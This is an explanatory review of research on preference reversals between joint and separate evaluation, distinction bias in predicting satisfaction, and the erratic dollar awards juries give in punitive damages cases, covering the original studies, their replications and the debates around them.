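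Hsee used the hypothesis to predict a reversal in hiring. In his study, 112 students imagined paying a programmer to work in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one $33,200 and the other $31,200. Among students who saw only one candidate, those who saw the experienced one offered $26,800 and those who saw the one with better grades offered $32,700. These students also said they had a much clearer idea of how good the grades were than of how much experience the candidate had.

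If a lack of information causes the reversal, providing the information should remove it. Hsee tested this with 202 students who priced CD changers, machines that hold several discs. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. All the students knew that less distortion meant better sound, but only half learned that distortion in most models ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%.

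| | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|
| Range unknown, both in view | $228 | $204 |
| Range unknown, seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| Range known, both in view | $222 | $186 |
| Range known, seen alone | $222 | $177 |

The reversal disappeared when students knew the range. The prominence effect can't explain this, because knowing the range doesn't change whether sound or capacity is more important.

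Hsee also produced a reversal by making an attribute easier to judge. When two televisions had meaningless scores for picture clarity and warranty, students favored the one with the clearer picture in both modes, though only slightly when they saw one at a time. When they learned that the warranty score was a number of months, they put a higher price on the television with the longer warranty in separate evaluation.

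### When less is worth more

In all these examples, each option is better in one respect. But Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, created pairs in which one option was better overall. In one study, 69 students imagined buying ice cream on a beach. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, which looked underfilled, and the other put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, which overflowed. In another study, 98 students saw life-size drawings without measurements, and the larger serving exactly filled its cup.

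A third study used dinnerware in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 intact pieces, and the larger set had the same 24 plus 8 cups (2 broken) and 8 saucers (7 broken). The larger set therefore had 7 more intact pieces, but the 104 students paid much less for it when they saw it alone.

| | Larger option, seen alone | Smaller option, seen alone | Larger option, both in view | Smaller option, both in view |
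|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream, with measurements | $1.66 | $2.26 | $1.85 | $1.56 |
| Ice cream, life-size drawings | $1.80 | $2.23 | $2.02 | $1.81 |
| Dinnerware | $23.25 | $32.69 | $32.03 | $29.70 |

Hsee argues that people who see only one serving don't know whether 7 or 8 ounces is generous, so they compare the ice cream with the cup. Similarly, people who see only one set compare the number of intact pieces with the size of the set. When people see both options, they compare them with each other.

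People can also judge an item by comparing it with others of the same kind. Hsee asked 83 students to imagine that a friend had given them either a $45 scarf from a store where scarves cost $5 to $50, or a $55 coat from a store where coats cost $50 to $500. The average generosity rating was 5.63 out of 6 for the friend who gave the scarf and 5.00 for the friend who gave the coat. The study did not test joint evaluation.

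Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade found the same pattern with public problems. People who saw one problem at a time rated cyanide fishing in coral reefs as more important than multiple myeloma, a cancer, among the elderly. People who saw both rated the cancer as more important. Hsee and colleagues suggest that cyanide fishing seems serious for an environmental problem, while this cancer seems minor for a threat to human health. The ranking of damages for different categories of legal case can reverse in a similar way.

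Hsee acknowledges that these results do not strictly violate the rule that people should prefer a better option to a worse one. Participants who saw only the overflowing cup did not know about the other serving, so only the experimenter could see that the prices were in the wrong order.

### General evaluability theory

In 2010, Hsee and Jiao Zhang extended the hypothesis into general evaluability theory, which concerns how strongly people respond to differences in an attribute's value. Their response depends on whether they evaluate the options jointly or separately, what they know about the attribute's usual values, and whether the attribute has a natural scale that they don't need to learn. A person can tell that a room is too cold without knowing the temperature of other rooms, but most people can't tell whether a diamond is large without having seen others.

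The theory predicts that people are least sensitive to an attribute when they see only one option, know little about typical values and have no innate sense of what is good. Improving any one of these conditions can make up for the others. This is why the ranking of the CD changers differed between joint and separate evaluation only when students didn't know the range of distortion.

It may also explain why people sometimes ignore the size of a problem. Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Hsee and colleagues point to a later study by Frederick and Fischhoff, in which quantity affected prices much more when the same people valued several quantities. But people who answer several such questions may also give higher prices for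 larger quantities to look consistent.

The classic reversals with bets seem to have a different cause, because they became more common when López-Pérez and Spiegelman had people keep a written record of the other bet. People already know that chances run from 0 to 100%, so they learn less from seeing the other bet.

### Fairness and money

Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for the reversal in the neighbor dispute that Bazerman, Loewenstein and White studied in 1992. Most people favored $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbor in joint evaluation, but $500 each in separate evaluation. Hsee and colleagues argue that people easily notice an unequal split but have trouble judging whether $600 is a good settlement.

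In a 1994 study by Bazerman and others, however, business students showed the same pattern with job offers. They favored higher pay when they saw offers together, even if the company paid similar people more, but favored lower pay that matched what similar people got when they saw offers one at a time. Hsee and colleagues acknowledge that these students must have known something about normal salaries, but suggest that a second offer made the salary even easier to judge.

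Another explanation is that people combine the numbers differently in the two modes. For example, suppose a sum of money feels as large as its square root, and people give their own money twice the weight of any gap between them and the neighbor. When they see one settlement at a time, they score each separately:

- $600 and $800: 2√600 − √200 ≈ 34.8
- $500 each: 2√500 ≈ 44.7

The equal split scores higher when each split is judged alone. When people see both, they may compare them one attribute at a time. The extra $100 for themselves then counts for 2√100 = 20, while the $200 gap counts for √200 ≈ 14.1, so the unequal split scores higher. A $100 difference has more effect when people consider it directly than when they value two large sums separately. This explanation works even if people know exactly what a normal settlement is.

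Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni proposed in 1998 that people in such cases feel they should consider money but want to consider fairness, and that what they want has more influence when they see only one option. Hsee and colleagues find this plausible for fairness but note that it doesn't determine whether grades or experience is the "should" attribute in hiring. It also doesn't explain why knowing the range of distortion removes a reversal.

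### The other option as information

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2014 that joint–separate reversals can be rational, because people learn from a second option what is normal. Someone who sees that one candidate has written 10 KY programs and another has written 70 learns something about how many programs KY programmers write, and would reasonably change their offers as a result.

Suppose an employer would pay an average programmer $30,000, plus or minus $100 for each program above or below the average number. Good grades add $2,000 and poor grades subtract $2,000. The employer doesn't know the average number of programs, so guesses that it equals the average among the candidates in view.

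| | Guess at the average | Offer to candidate with 70 programs, poor grades | Offer to candidate with 10 programs, good grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the experienced candidate | 70 | $28,000 | – |
| Sees only the candidate with good grades | 10 | – | $32,000 |
| Sees both | 40 | $31,000 | $29,000 |

The order reverses even though the employer's values never change. A less crude guess can also produce the reversal. In this example, it occurs whenever seeing one candidate moves the employer's guess more than a third of the way from its starting point toward that candidate's number.

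On this view the effect isn't a preference reversal, because no employer who knew about both candidates preferred the one with fewer programs. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, therefore propose that researchers test rationality by asking whether people's answers change across contexts by the amount their new beliefs would justify, rather than whether the answers stay the same. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, extend this defense to procedure invariance.

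The argument doesn't contradict the evaluability hypothesis about which attribute gains influence. It contradicts the idea that the change is a mistake.

### Experiments that separate the two readings

Most of the experiments above fit both accounts. For example, both predict that the reversal will disappear for students who know the range of distortion, because they don't need a second CD changer to learn it.

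Adding a third option gives a better test. If people who see two candidates can already compare them, the evaluability hypothesis gives no clear reason why a third should change their order. But if the third has written 700 KY programs, an employer may conclude that 10 and 70 are both low, and go back to judging the first two by their grades. Sher and McKenzie predicted such reversals within joint evaluation, and reported that the results of three experiments fit their model closely. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) also reports two studies in which adding a third option changed the usual reversal. These studies are weaker evidence, because a third option can affect choices in other ways, such as by making one of the others look like a compromise.

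Researchers can also ask people what they believe, as Leong and others did in a framing experiment that McKenzie and colleagues describe. People inferred that a basketball player was above average if they read how often he made his shots rather than how often he missed. Blocking such inferences weakened the effect of the wording. In the hiring case, researchers could ask people how many programs a typical candidate has written and check whether their offers vary with their guesses.

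Reversals involving attributes that people already understand are harder for the information account to explain, since a second option should teach them little. The business students' job offers are one example, and Lemli and Landy (2025) provide another in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*. Across three studies, 500 people judged how ethical it would be to fund different cancer treatments. One treatment in each pair saved more patients, and the other caused less suffering.

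People gave survival more weight when they saw the treatments side by side than when they saw them one after another. This suggests that direct comparison matters in itself, because people who saw the treatments one after another still saw them all in the end, and a chance of survival has a familiar scale. The evidence isn't conclusive, because they judged the early treatments before seeing the later ones.

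Lemli and Landy also found that survival had more weight in matching than in choices or ratings. This is the opposite of the prominence effect if survival is the most important attribute, but they point out that survival may not be the most important, since suffering is vivid and easy to judge. Scale compatibility could also contribute, because participants filled in numbers for survival.

### Replications and practical decisions

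In 2023 Andrew Vonasch and colleagues published a replication of the gift, ice cream and dinnerware studies, for which they had preregistered their plan. In all three, the less valuable option again did better when people saw only one option. When people saw both, the results were less consistent, and people did not price the larger dinnerware set significantly higher.

Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated the hiring study as part of an online experiment with 896 Americans and found a similar result. In separate evaluation, the candidate with better grades got higher offers, by about half a standard deviation. But people who saw both candidates offered them almost the same salary, whereas Hsee's students had offered the experienced one somewhat more, though that difference was uncertain (p = 0.1).

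These replications strongly support the claim that a second option changes how much an attribute counts. They give less support to the claim that the ranking fully reverses, which also depends on the size of each option's advantage.

The effect also appears outside studies of students' imaginary purchases. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) describes a baseball-card experiment by the economist John List. When people saw only one package, they tended to value 10 valuable cards more highly than 10 valuable cards plus 3 less valuable ones, but when they saw both packages, they tended to value the larger one more highly.

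The effect also appears in health care and charity. Lemli and Landy describe a study in which travel distance predicted people's views of health-care providers seen one at a time, but a procedure's success rate mattered more when people could compare providers. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* reports that people who saw one charity gave more if its administrative costs were low, regardless of how many lives it saved per dollar, while people who saw two charities based their donations on the lives saved.

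### Is joint evaluation the better guide?

The case for joint evaluation is strongest when one option is plainly better, as with the ice cream and dinnerware, because seeing both options prevents an obvious mistake. Joint evaluation also helps when the hard-to-judge attribute is the one people care about most, such as lives saved. Hsee and colleagues cite a study by Frisch and Jones, who asked people to recall decisions that had turned out very well or very badly. The good and bad decisions differed most in whether people had considered alternatives, though people may remember a decision as careless because it turned out badly.

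The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *On preferring A to B while also preferring B to A* that it is "far too simple" to trust joint evaluation just because it offers more information. He cites an experiment by Lowenthal with two imaginary candidates for Congress. One would create 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanor conviction, and the other would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. People voted for the candidate with the conviction when they saw both, but rated the other more highly when they saw one at a time. Which answer is better depends on how much people can learn about a politician from a conviction, and seeing the candidates together doesn't help them work that out.

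The unequal job offers raise a similar problem. Hsee points out that being paid less than a colleague can affect a person's status and relationships at work, so fairness is a legitimate reason to refuse an offer. Joint evaluation reduces the influence of fairness, just as it reduces the influence of cup size, which is not a legitimate reason to pay more for ice cream.

Comparison can even create a bias. Fox and Tversky found that people avoided bets with unknown odds when they could compare them with bets with known odds, but not when they saw only one kind. Standard expected utility theory treats this avoidance as a mistake, which separate evaluation prevents in this case. Jian (2025), in *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison*, raises a more general worry that contrast with a reference point can distort how people judge an option. A difference that looked large in the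 store may also hardly affect people's satisfaction if they later live with only one option.

Whoever chooses the comparison can also affect the result of joint evaluation. If a product is better than a rival in ways that are hard to judge but worse in ways that are easy to judge, Hsee advises the manufacturer to advertise it against the rival, and to advertise it alone if the reverse is true. A job candidate could use the same reasoning to decide whether to interview on the same day as a competitor.

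Giving people the usual range of each attribute avoids some of this, because it helps them judge an option without letting a seller or an employer choose what it is compared with. In the CD changer experiment, this was enough to make separate evaluation produce the same order as joint evaluation. It works only if the range is accurate, and people must still decide how much weight a conviction or an unfair salary deserves.

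## Distinction bias: how side-by-side comparison mispredicts satisfaction

When joint and separate evaluation produce different rankings, the reversal alone doesn't show which ranking serves the person better. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, proposed judging both rankings by how happy people are with what they get. They used Daniel Kahneman's distinction between predicted utility (how happy people expect an option to make them), decision utility (the value implied by their choices) and experienced utility (how happy the option actually makes them).

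Hsee and Zhang argue that people usually compare options before they choose, but afterward live with only one. Suppose someone has to choose between an interesting job that pays $60,000 and a tedious one that pays $70,000. The $10,000 gap looks large when the offers are side by side. Once they start work, they will rarely think about the salary they turned down, but they will notice every day whether the work is dull. The comparison may therefore lead them to overestimate how much happier the extra money will make them, and to take the wrong job. Hsee and Zhang call this overestimate distinction bias.

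### Two value curves

Hsee and Zhang use two curves to describe how people evaluate an attribute. In joint evaluation the curve rises steadily, because people can see that each value is better than the one below it. In separate evaluation the curve jumps at zero, or at another reference point such as an average, and is nearly flat elsewhere, because people can tell whether a value is good or bad but not how good or how bad.

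Write J for the joint curve and S for the separate one. People who compare a value x with a better value y will overpredict the difference between them if

J(y) − J(x) > S(y) − S(x).

For example, suppose J(x) = x, while S is 3 for every gain and −3 for every loss. People who compare a gain of 2 with a gain of 4 will predict a difference of 2 in their happiness, but will feel no difference. People who compare a loss of 1 with a gain of 1 will also predict a difference of 2, but will feel a difference of 6.

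Comparison exaggerates the difference between two values on the same side of the reference point, which differ only in degree. Values on opposite sides differ in kind, as pleasant and unpleasant work do, and people notice that difference even when they have only one option. The theory implies that people are unlikely to exaggerate differences in kind, though not that they predict them accurately.

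The reference point depends on what a person knows. An investor who knows that the average return is 11% will see 2% as bad and 20% as good, although both are gains.

### Selling poems and reading words

In Hsee and Zhang's first study, 249 students imagined they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. One group compared four sales figures and predicted how they would feel about each, from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy). Four other groups each saw one figure and rated how they felt about it.

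| Copies sold | Average rating, all four in view | Average rating, one in view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Going from 80 copies to 240 added 5.20 points when students compared the figures (joint evaluation), but only 0.72 when they didn't (separate evaluation). The first 80 copies added 1.68 points in joint evaluation and 4.96 in separate evaluation, so students who compared greatly underpredicted the effect of the difference in kind between selling no copies and selling some. In another version, students learned a professor's grade for the book instead of its sales. The curves for joint and separate evaluation then almost coincided, presumably because students can easily judge a grade on its own.

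The poem study compares two sets of imagined feelings, because nobody in it sold anything. The second study, with 360 students, included real experience. Some read a list of 10 or 25 words, either positive ones such as "love" or negative ones such as "hatred", and rated their happiness afterward. Others compared all four tasks and predicted how each would make them feel.

The students who compared the tasks expected 25 positive words to make them 0.70 points happier than 10, and 25 negative words to make them 0.67 points less happy than 10. Among students who read a list, its length made no significant difference to their happiness. Predictions were much more accurate when students compared positive words with negative ones. They expected 10 positive words to make them 2.03 points happier than 10 negative words, and the actual difference was 2.07. Other students saw only one task and predicted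 how they would feel about it. Their answers resembled those of the students who read a list, which suggests that the comparison caused the errors, not a lack of experience with the task.

### A failure with more chocolate

The third study tested whether these errors lead to bad choices. Its 243 participants were students at a Chinese university. One option was to write about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, and the other was to write about a success while eating a 5-gram one. They could eat the chocolate only while they wrote. Some students chose for themselves, others chose for fellow students who would never learn about the other option, and the rest received one option without choosing.

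In both groups of choosers, 65% picked the failure with the larger chocolate. But students who were given that option rated their overall experience −0.71 on average, on a scale from −4 to 4, while those given the success with the smaller chocolate averaged 2.41. Among students who chose for themselves, the averages for the same two options were 0.09 and 2.61.

The choosers also predicted how the tasks and the chocolates would each affect happiness. The table compares these predictions with what people later reported.

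| | Success minus failure | Large minus small chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted for others | 2.71 | 2.20 |
| Reported by people given one option | 4.52 | −0.29 |
| Predicted for themselves | 3.13 | 1.29 |
| Reported by the same people afterward | 3.85 | 0.64 |

Neither reported difference between the chocolates was statistically significant. Hsee and Zhang conclude that choosers overpredicted the effect of chocolate size but not the effect of the task. However, the larger chocolate always came with recalling a failure, and the unpleasant memory may have made it less enjoyable. Isolating the effect of size would require giving some people the larger chocolate while they recalled a success.

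The predictions also don't fully explain the choices. If students had added up the two differences they predicted, the average student in either group would have favored the success. A minority with strong feelings can differ from the average, but the chocolate may also have counted for more when students chose than when they predicted its effect alone.

One possible reason is what Hsee and others call lay rationalism, a tendency to choose by attributes that seem objective, such as size. In one of their studies, most people chose a large chocolate shaped like a cockroach over a small one shaped like a heart, although most expected to enjoy the small one more. But lay rationalism does not fit another of Hsee and Zhang's results. When they asked 33 more students which option would make other people happier, 66% named the failure with the larger chocolate.

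Whichever explanation is right, most choosers picked the option that left people less happy. Hsee and Zhang found the same pattern in an experiment with pictures and noise. Choosers preferred a picture of an ugly adult with a 72-decibel noise to a picture of a cute baby with a 78-decibel noise, but people were happier when they experienced the baby and the louder noise.

The findings matter especially for people who decide for others. Lawyers, parents and officials often compare options that the people affected will never see together. Even if they mean well and share those people's tastes, they may give too much weight to differences noticeable only in comparison.

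### The replication and the problem of shared scales

In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021) repeated and extended the first two studies with 824 online participants. The poem study replicated. People who compared the scenarios overpredicted the difference between 80 and 160 copies and between 160 and 240, but not between 0 and 80. The word study did not replicate, because people who compared the tasks did not consistently overpredict the effect of a longer list. Anvari and colleagues describe the support for distinction bias as mixed.

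In the study that replicated, everyone imagined their feelings. It is good evidence that people respond more to differences in degree when they compare options, but weaker evidence that they mispredict real experience. The word study's failure to replicate isn't decisive either, because participants copied and pasted the words, whereas the original students read them. The chocolate study is more relevant to actual choices, but this replication did not include it. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other replications.

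Another difficulty is that the separate curve comes from the ratings of different people, who may not use the scale in the same way. In 1999 Michael Birnbaum reported that people who saw only the number 9 rated it larger than other people rated 221. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, traced this result to the 1–10 scale, on which about half of the participants rated 9 as a 9. On a slider without numbers, participants rated 221 higher.

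But the slider didn't remove the problem altogether. People who rated −2 judged it to be larger than a separate group judged 2 to be (2.37 versus 1.58 on a scale from 1 to 10). Leong and colleagues suggest that −2 makes people think of negative numbers, and it seems larger compared with them.

Something similar could flatten the separate curve in the poem study. A student who imagines selling 240 copies may think of successful poets, while one who imagines selling 80 may think of poets who sell almost nothing. They could then give similar ratings even if the first would be much happier. But if these comparisons change how people feel and not just how they use the scale, the flat curve reflects a real similarity in their happiness. Ratings alone can't show which is happening. This is less of a worry for the overall result of the chocolate study, where the average rating was slightly below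 neutral for one option and well above it for the other.

### When later experience is separate

To illustrate the practical problem, Hsee and Zhang describe a man shopping for expensive loudspeakers. He liked the look of one model and found the other ugly, but the ugly one sounded slightly better when he compared them in a soundproof room, so he bought it. At home, its appearance annoyed him so much that he moved it to the basement. Hsee and Zhang suggest that he should have listened to each model in a different room, written down his overall impression and taken a break between them.

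This advice assumes that he will later hear only one pair. Hsee and Zhang accept that people sometimes experience options side by side, and recommend choosing in the evaluation mode in which the person will experience the result. For example, someone buying a dress for a party should compare dresses, because the guests will too.

Salaries are harder to classify. Hsee and Zhang use their theory to explain why happiness hasn't risen across generations as people have become wealthier, since people don't usually compare their income with their grandparents'. But they also think occasional comparison with neighbors helps explain why richer people are somewhat happier than poorer people in the same society. If so, the person with two job offers will sometimes mind earning $10,000 less, especially if their friends earn more. The evidence on wealth also doesn't test the theory well, because happiness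 could also have stayed flat if people adapted to higher incomes or raised their aspirations.

Jian argues on philosophical grounds for sometimes relying on separate evaluation. A buyer might want a car expensive enough to be a status symbol. A Jaguar seems to qualify next to a very cheap Kia, although it wouldn't if the buyer considered it alone. Choosing the Jaguar is self-defeating because the Kia is no longer an option after the purchase, and without that contrast the Jaguar loses its appeal. Jian calls this loss of appeal "post-choice disenchantment".

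The argument applies to people who stop thinking about an option once they can no longer choose it. Someone who keeps thinking about the rejected car may still enjoy the contrast or come to regret the choice. Jian also limits the problem to people who don't foresee the change in how they will feel. A buyer who does foresee it can still compare the cars by how each will seem on its own, weighing a disappointing Jaguar against a Kia they like.

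### Whether happiness is the right standard

The case for using experience as a standard is that people's intuitions about it can be badly wrong. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) argues that global priorities researchers, who study how to do the most good with limited resources, should rely on measures of how people actually feel about their lives. It says that people who rely on intuition are likely to underestimate how bad mental illness and chronic pain are, because those who have these conditions adapt to them poorly and others find them hard to imagine.

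However, a measure of how people feel about their lives covers much more than a rating taken just after they eat a chocolate. A higher salary might not improve an ordinary day, but it could pay for a child's education or let the person retire early. People may also want things for reasons other than happiness. A student might write about a failure in order to learn from it, and be right to do so even if the writing is unpleasant.

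Hsee and Zhang therefore recommend separate evaluation only when the aim is to enjoy the chosen option and the person will experience it without the other options to compare it with. A college admissions officer should compare all the applicants, because the aim is to find the students with the most academic potential, not later satisfaction with each one.

### Differences that people don't feel

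Suppose one smoke alarm detects 99% of fires and another detects 90%, but the second looks better on the ceiling. In 1,000 fires, the first would miss 10 and the second would miss 100. Most buyers will never have a fire, so they will see the alarm every day but never experience the difference in detection. If they choose by imagining life with each alarm, they will probably buy the less reliable one.

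A defender of experienced utility could reasonably reply that the total should include the suffering of people whose alarm fails, which could well favor the first alarm. But to find this total, buyers have to compare the detection rates and consider how bad a missed fire would be. They can't find it by concentrating on how each alarm would make them feel. Separate evaluation can therefore fail as a method even if happiness is the right standard.

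Satisfaction can also fail to reflect accuracy. If one cancer test misses 2% of tumors and another misses 8%, patients who wrongly get the all-clear will feel just as relieved as those who rightly get it, so their satisfaction that day can't show which test is better. Similarly, a reader may be satisfied with an AI system's answer that contains an error they didn't notice.

In other cases, someone else bears the consequences. Donors may feel equally good about two charities even if one saves many more lives for the same money. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* defines the bias as weighting an attribute by how easy it is to judge, instead of by criteria that seem more relevant on reflection. By that definition, ignoring the number of lives saved is a mistake even if the donor never feels the difference.

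Lemli and Landy observe that the attributes people can judge only by comparison are almost always quantitative, whereas those they can judge in isolation are often qualitative. If people evaluated every option separately, they would therefore have trouble mainly with numbers, including survival rates and error rates. They can avoid this by judging some attributes separately and others by comparison. Someone buying a smoke alarm could look at each model on its own to decide whether they would mind seeing it every day, and then compare the detection rates side by side.

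## Outrage ratings and dollar awards in punitive damages

In an American civil trial, compensatory damages make up for the plaintiff's loss. If the defendant behaved especially badly, the jury in most states can add punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter others. Harvard Law School's *Punitive Damages*, a summary of a 2002 book, describes two identical cases against BMW before the same judge in Alabama. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages, and the other awarded none.

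The two juries may have disagreed about how badly BMW had behaved, or they may have agreed about that but disagreed about how many dollars to award for it.

### The outrage model

*Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) argues that the main problem is expressing punishment in dollars. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) presents the same experiment for lawyers and explains the theory behind it, the outrage model. In this model, a juror first feels outrage at what the defendant did. The outrage and the harm to the victim together determine how severely the juror wants to punish. The juror then turns this wish into a sum of money, taking into account factors such as the company's size, since a sum that would ruin a small firm may hardly affect a large one.

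Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, a draft of a 2002 article, write the model as a product:

award = outrageousness of the behavior × severity of the harm × translation factor

The translation factor is the number of dollars a juror attaches to each unit of punishment. According to the model, jurors mostly agree about how outrageous and harmful an act is, but have no shared sense of whether a grossly reckless act deserves $50,000 or $1 million.

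A rating scale largely avoids this problem because it has two ends, defined by labels such as "no punishment" and "extremely severe punishment." Dollars form a magnitude scale, which has a meaningful zero but no upper limit. Researchers who use such scales in the laboratory usually fix the unit, or modulus, by telling everyone that a certain sound, for example, has a loudness of 5. If they don't, people choose their own units. One person may give a sound 200 and another give it 10, but if the first then gives a louder sound 500, the second will probably give it about 25.

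Jurors have no modulus, meaning a reference case with a set dollar value. Suppose three jurors agree exactly about three cases, but Ana thinks in units of $50,000, Ben in units of $250,000 and Cara in units of $1 million.

| | Rating by all three (0–6) | Ana's award | Ben's award | Cara's award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild case | 1 | $50,000 | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Moderate case | 2 | $100,000 | $500,000 | $2 million |
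| Severe case | 5 | $250,000 | $1.25 million | $5 million |

Each juror puts the cases in the same order and thinks the severe case is five times as bad as the mild one. But courts normally use a different jury for each case. If jurors like Cara hear the mild case and jurors like Ana hear the severe one, the milder wrongdoer will pay $1 million and the worse one $250,000. A juror's choice of unit raises or lowers all of that juror's awards without changing their order, but it can put cases in the wrong order when different jurors set the awards.

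### What the simulated juries agreed on

The experiment included 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each read ten short cases in which a customer sued a company over an injury. The researchers varied the size of the company and, in four of the cases, the severity of the injury, which made 28 versions. Participants assumed that the plaintiff had already won $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behavior was from 0 to 6, a second rated how severely the company deserved punishment on the same scale, and a third named a sum in punitive damages.

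Demographic groups ranked the cases almost identically by deserved punishment. The correlation between men's and women's average ratings was 0.97, and between Black and white participants' it was 0.98. Women's ratings were slightly more severe than men's, by about a third of a point.

Averages over large groups hide disagreement between individuals, and a real jury has only 12 members. The researchers therefore simulated juries by drawing 12 answers at random for each of the 28 versions and treating the median as the verdict. They then drew 28 new juries and measured how closely the two sets of verdicts agreed.

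| Correlation between two sets of juries | 12 members | 30 members |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage ratings | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment ratings | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Dollar awards | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In one case against a large company, the middle 95% of simulated awards ran from $500,000 to $15 million. Dollar juries were so erratic that punishment juries, which set no dollar amounts, were a better guide to what the public would award. Punishment juries' verdicts had a correlation of 0.77 with the median award of all participants, compared with 0.69 for dollar juries' verdicts.

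Most of the differences between ratings and awards were noise, because cases with higher ratings generally had higher typical awards. But some differences were systematic. One case against a medium-sized company had an average punishment rating of 5.02 and a median award of $500,000. Another, against a large company, had a slightly lower rating of 4.92 and a median award of $1.9 million. Company size had no significant effect on ratings, but awards averaged about $1 million against large companies and about $526,000 against medium-sized ones.

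This apparent preference reversal between rating and pricing has a simpler explanation than scale compatibility. If people want a punishment to hurt, a richer company must pay more for the same degree of punishment. The two questions are then not logically equivalent, so the cases can rank differently on them without violating procedure invariance. Scale compatibility might still contribute if jurors know the company's profits in dollars.

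### What happens when jurors talk

Members of the simulated juries never spoke to each other. Discussion could let the jurors on one jury settle on a common unit, but different juries might settle on different units.

In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) found that deliberation made mock juries' dollar awards higher and even less predictable. Some juries awarded more than any member had proposed. They attribute the increase to a "rhetorical asymmetry" in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more than arguments for a lower one. Deliberation also raised high punishment ratings, but it lowered low ones.

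The effect on dollars suggests that the 1998 simulation underestimated how much jury awards vary, because it used the median juror's award as the verdict. If the jurors who want the largest awards have more influence, the verdict will depend on whether a jury includes someone like Cara, and this varies more from jury to jury than the median does. Sunstein and colleagues report that awards from mock juries that had heard the same case sometimes differed by a factor of 100 or more.

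### Comparing an injury with a fraud

All the cases in the 1998 experiment involved injured customers. The 2002 article asks what happens when people compare different kinds of harm.

Sunstein and colleagues expected jurors to compare a fraud with other frauds and an injury with other injuries, much as Hsee's students judged a scarf against other scarves. If so, a general belief that physical harm is worse than financial harm would have little influence until jurors considered a case of each together. This idea is close to Hsee's evaluability hypothesis, because it treats the category of harm as an attribute that is hard to take into account without a comparison.

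The researchers recruited 1,035 people, again from Travis County. Each judged one case alone, then compared it with a case from the other category. In one pair, a childproof safety cap failed and a child needed hospital treatment, while another company sold repainted cars as new. Compensation was $500,000 in every case. Two thirds of the participants named a dollar award, and the rest rated the deserved punishment from 0 to 8.

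The median award for the injury cases, averaged over three pairs, was $1 million when people judged them alone and $2.25 million when they compared them with a financial case. Awards in the financial cases did not change significantly. Ratings followed the same pattern. So did people's answers about public causes, including the pair of cyanide fishing and cancer among the elderly: people valued causes that protected human health more highly when they compared them with environmental ones.

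Sunstein and colleagues call such shifts "judgment reversals", but they use the term for any large change in a judgment, even if the two cases stay in the same order. Whether the order changes depends on the size of the financial award. A $1.5 million award for fraud ranks above a $1 million award for injury when people judge each case alone, but below it when comparison raises the injury award to $2.25 million.

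The order of punitive awards could change more easily in real trials, because compensation varies and jurors use it as an anchor. Suppose a fraud victim has won $10 million in compensation and an injured person $500,000. Sunstein and colleagues expected that people judging each case alone would give the fraud victim the larger punitive award, but that many people comparing the two would go by the kind of harm instead. They mention preliminary evidence that supports this.

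In the main experiment, the comparison always came second, so the order of the cases changed along with the evaluation mode. But if people simply became harsher as they went on, the financial awards should have risen too.

When two product liability cases get awards in the wrong order because the juries used different units, the error is random, and other juries could as easily have made the opposite one. Larger juries reduce this kind of error, as the rise in the correlation from 0.42 to 0.80 shows, but they don't reduce the systematic effect of category. If a thousand people judge an injury alone, their median precisely measures how people judge injuries alone, but it is no closer to what they would award after comparing the injury with a fraud. Replacing dollars with ratings doesn't remove this effect either, because the ratings shifted too.

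### Do real awards look erratic?

Eisenberg, Rachlinski and Wells (2002), in *Reconciling experimental incoherence with real-world coherence in punitive damages*, accept the experimental results but point out that real awards do not look chaotic. Juries rarely award punitive damages and mostly confine them to intentional misconduct. The amounts are strongly related to compensatory damages, and judges who decide cases without a jury behave similarly. Appeals and settlements then reduce many high awards. On this view, courts have learned to manage a real weakness in human judgment.

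Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2002), in *Is Incoherence Outrageous?*, reply that compensation explains only 46–47% of the variation in punitive awards in the studies that find them predictable. Those studies also analyze the logarithm of the award. On a base-10 scale, $10,000 becomes 4 and $1 million becomes 6, so a hundredfold difference in what a company pays looks modest. Even in logarithms, explaining 46% of the variance reduces the typical prediction error by only about 27%, because √0.54 is about 0.73.

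Verdict data also can't show directly how often a second jury would have agreed with the first, because courts rarely try the same case twice. Unexplained variation could come from erratic jurors or from facts about the cases that researchers did not record. Simulated juries solve this problem because they all judge the same facts.

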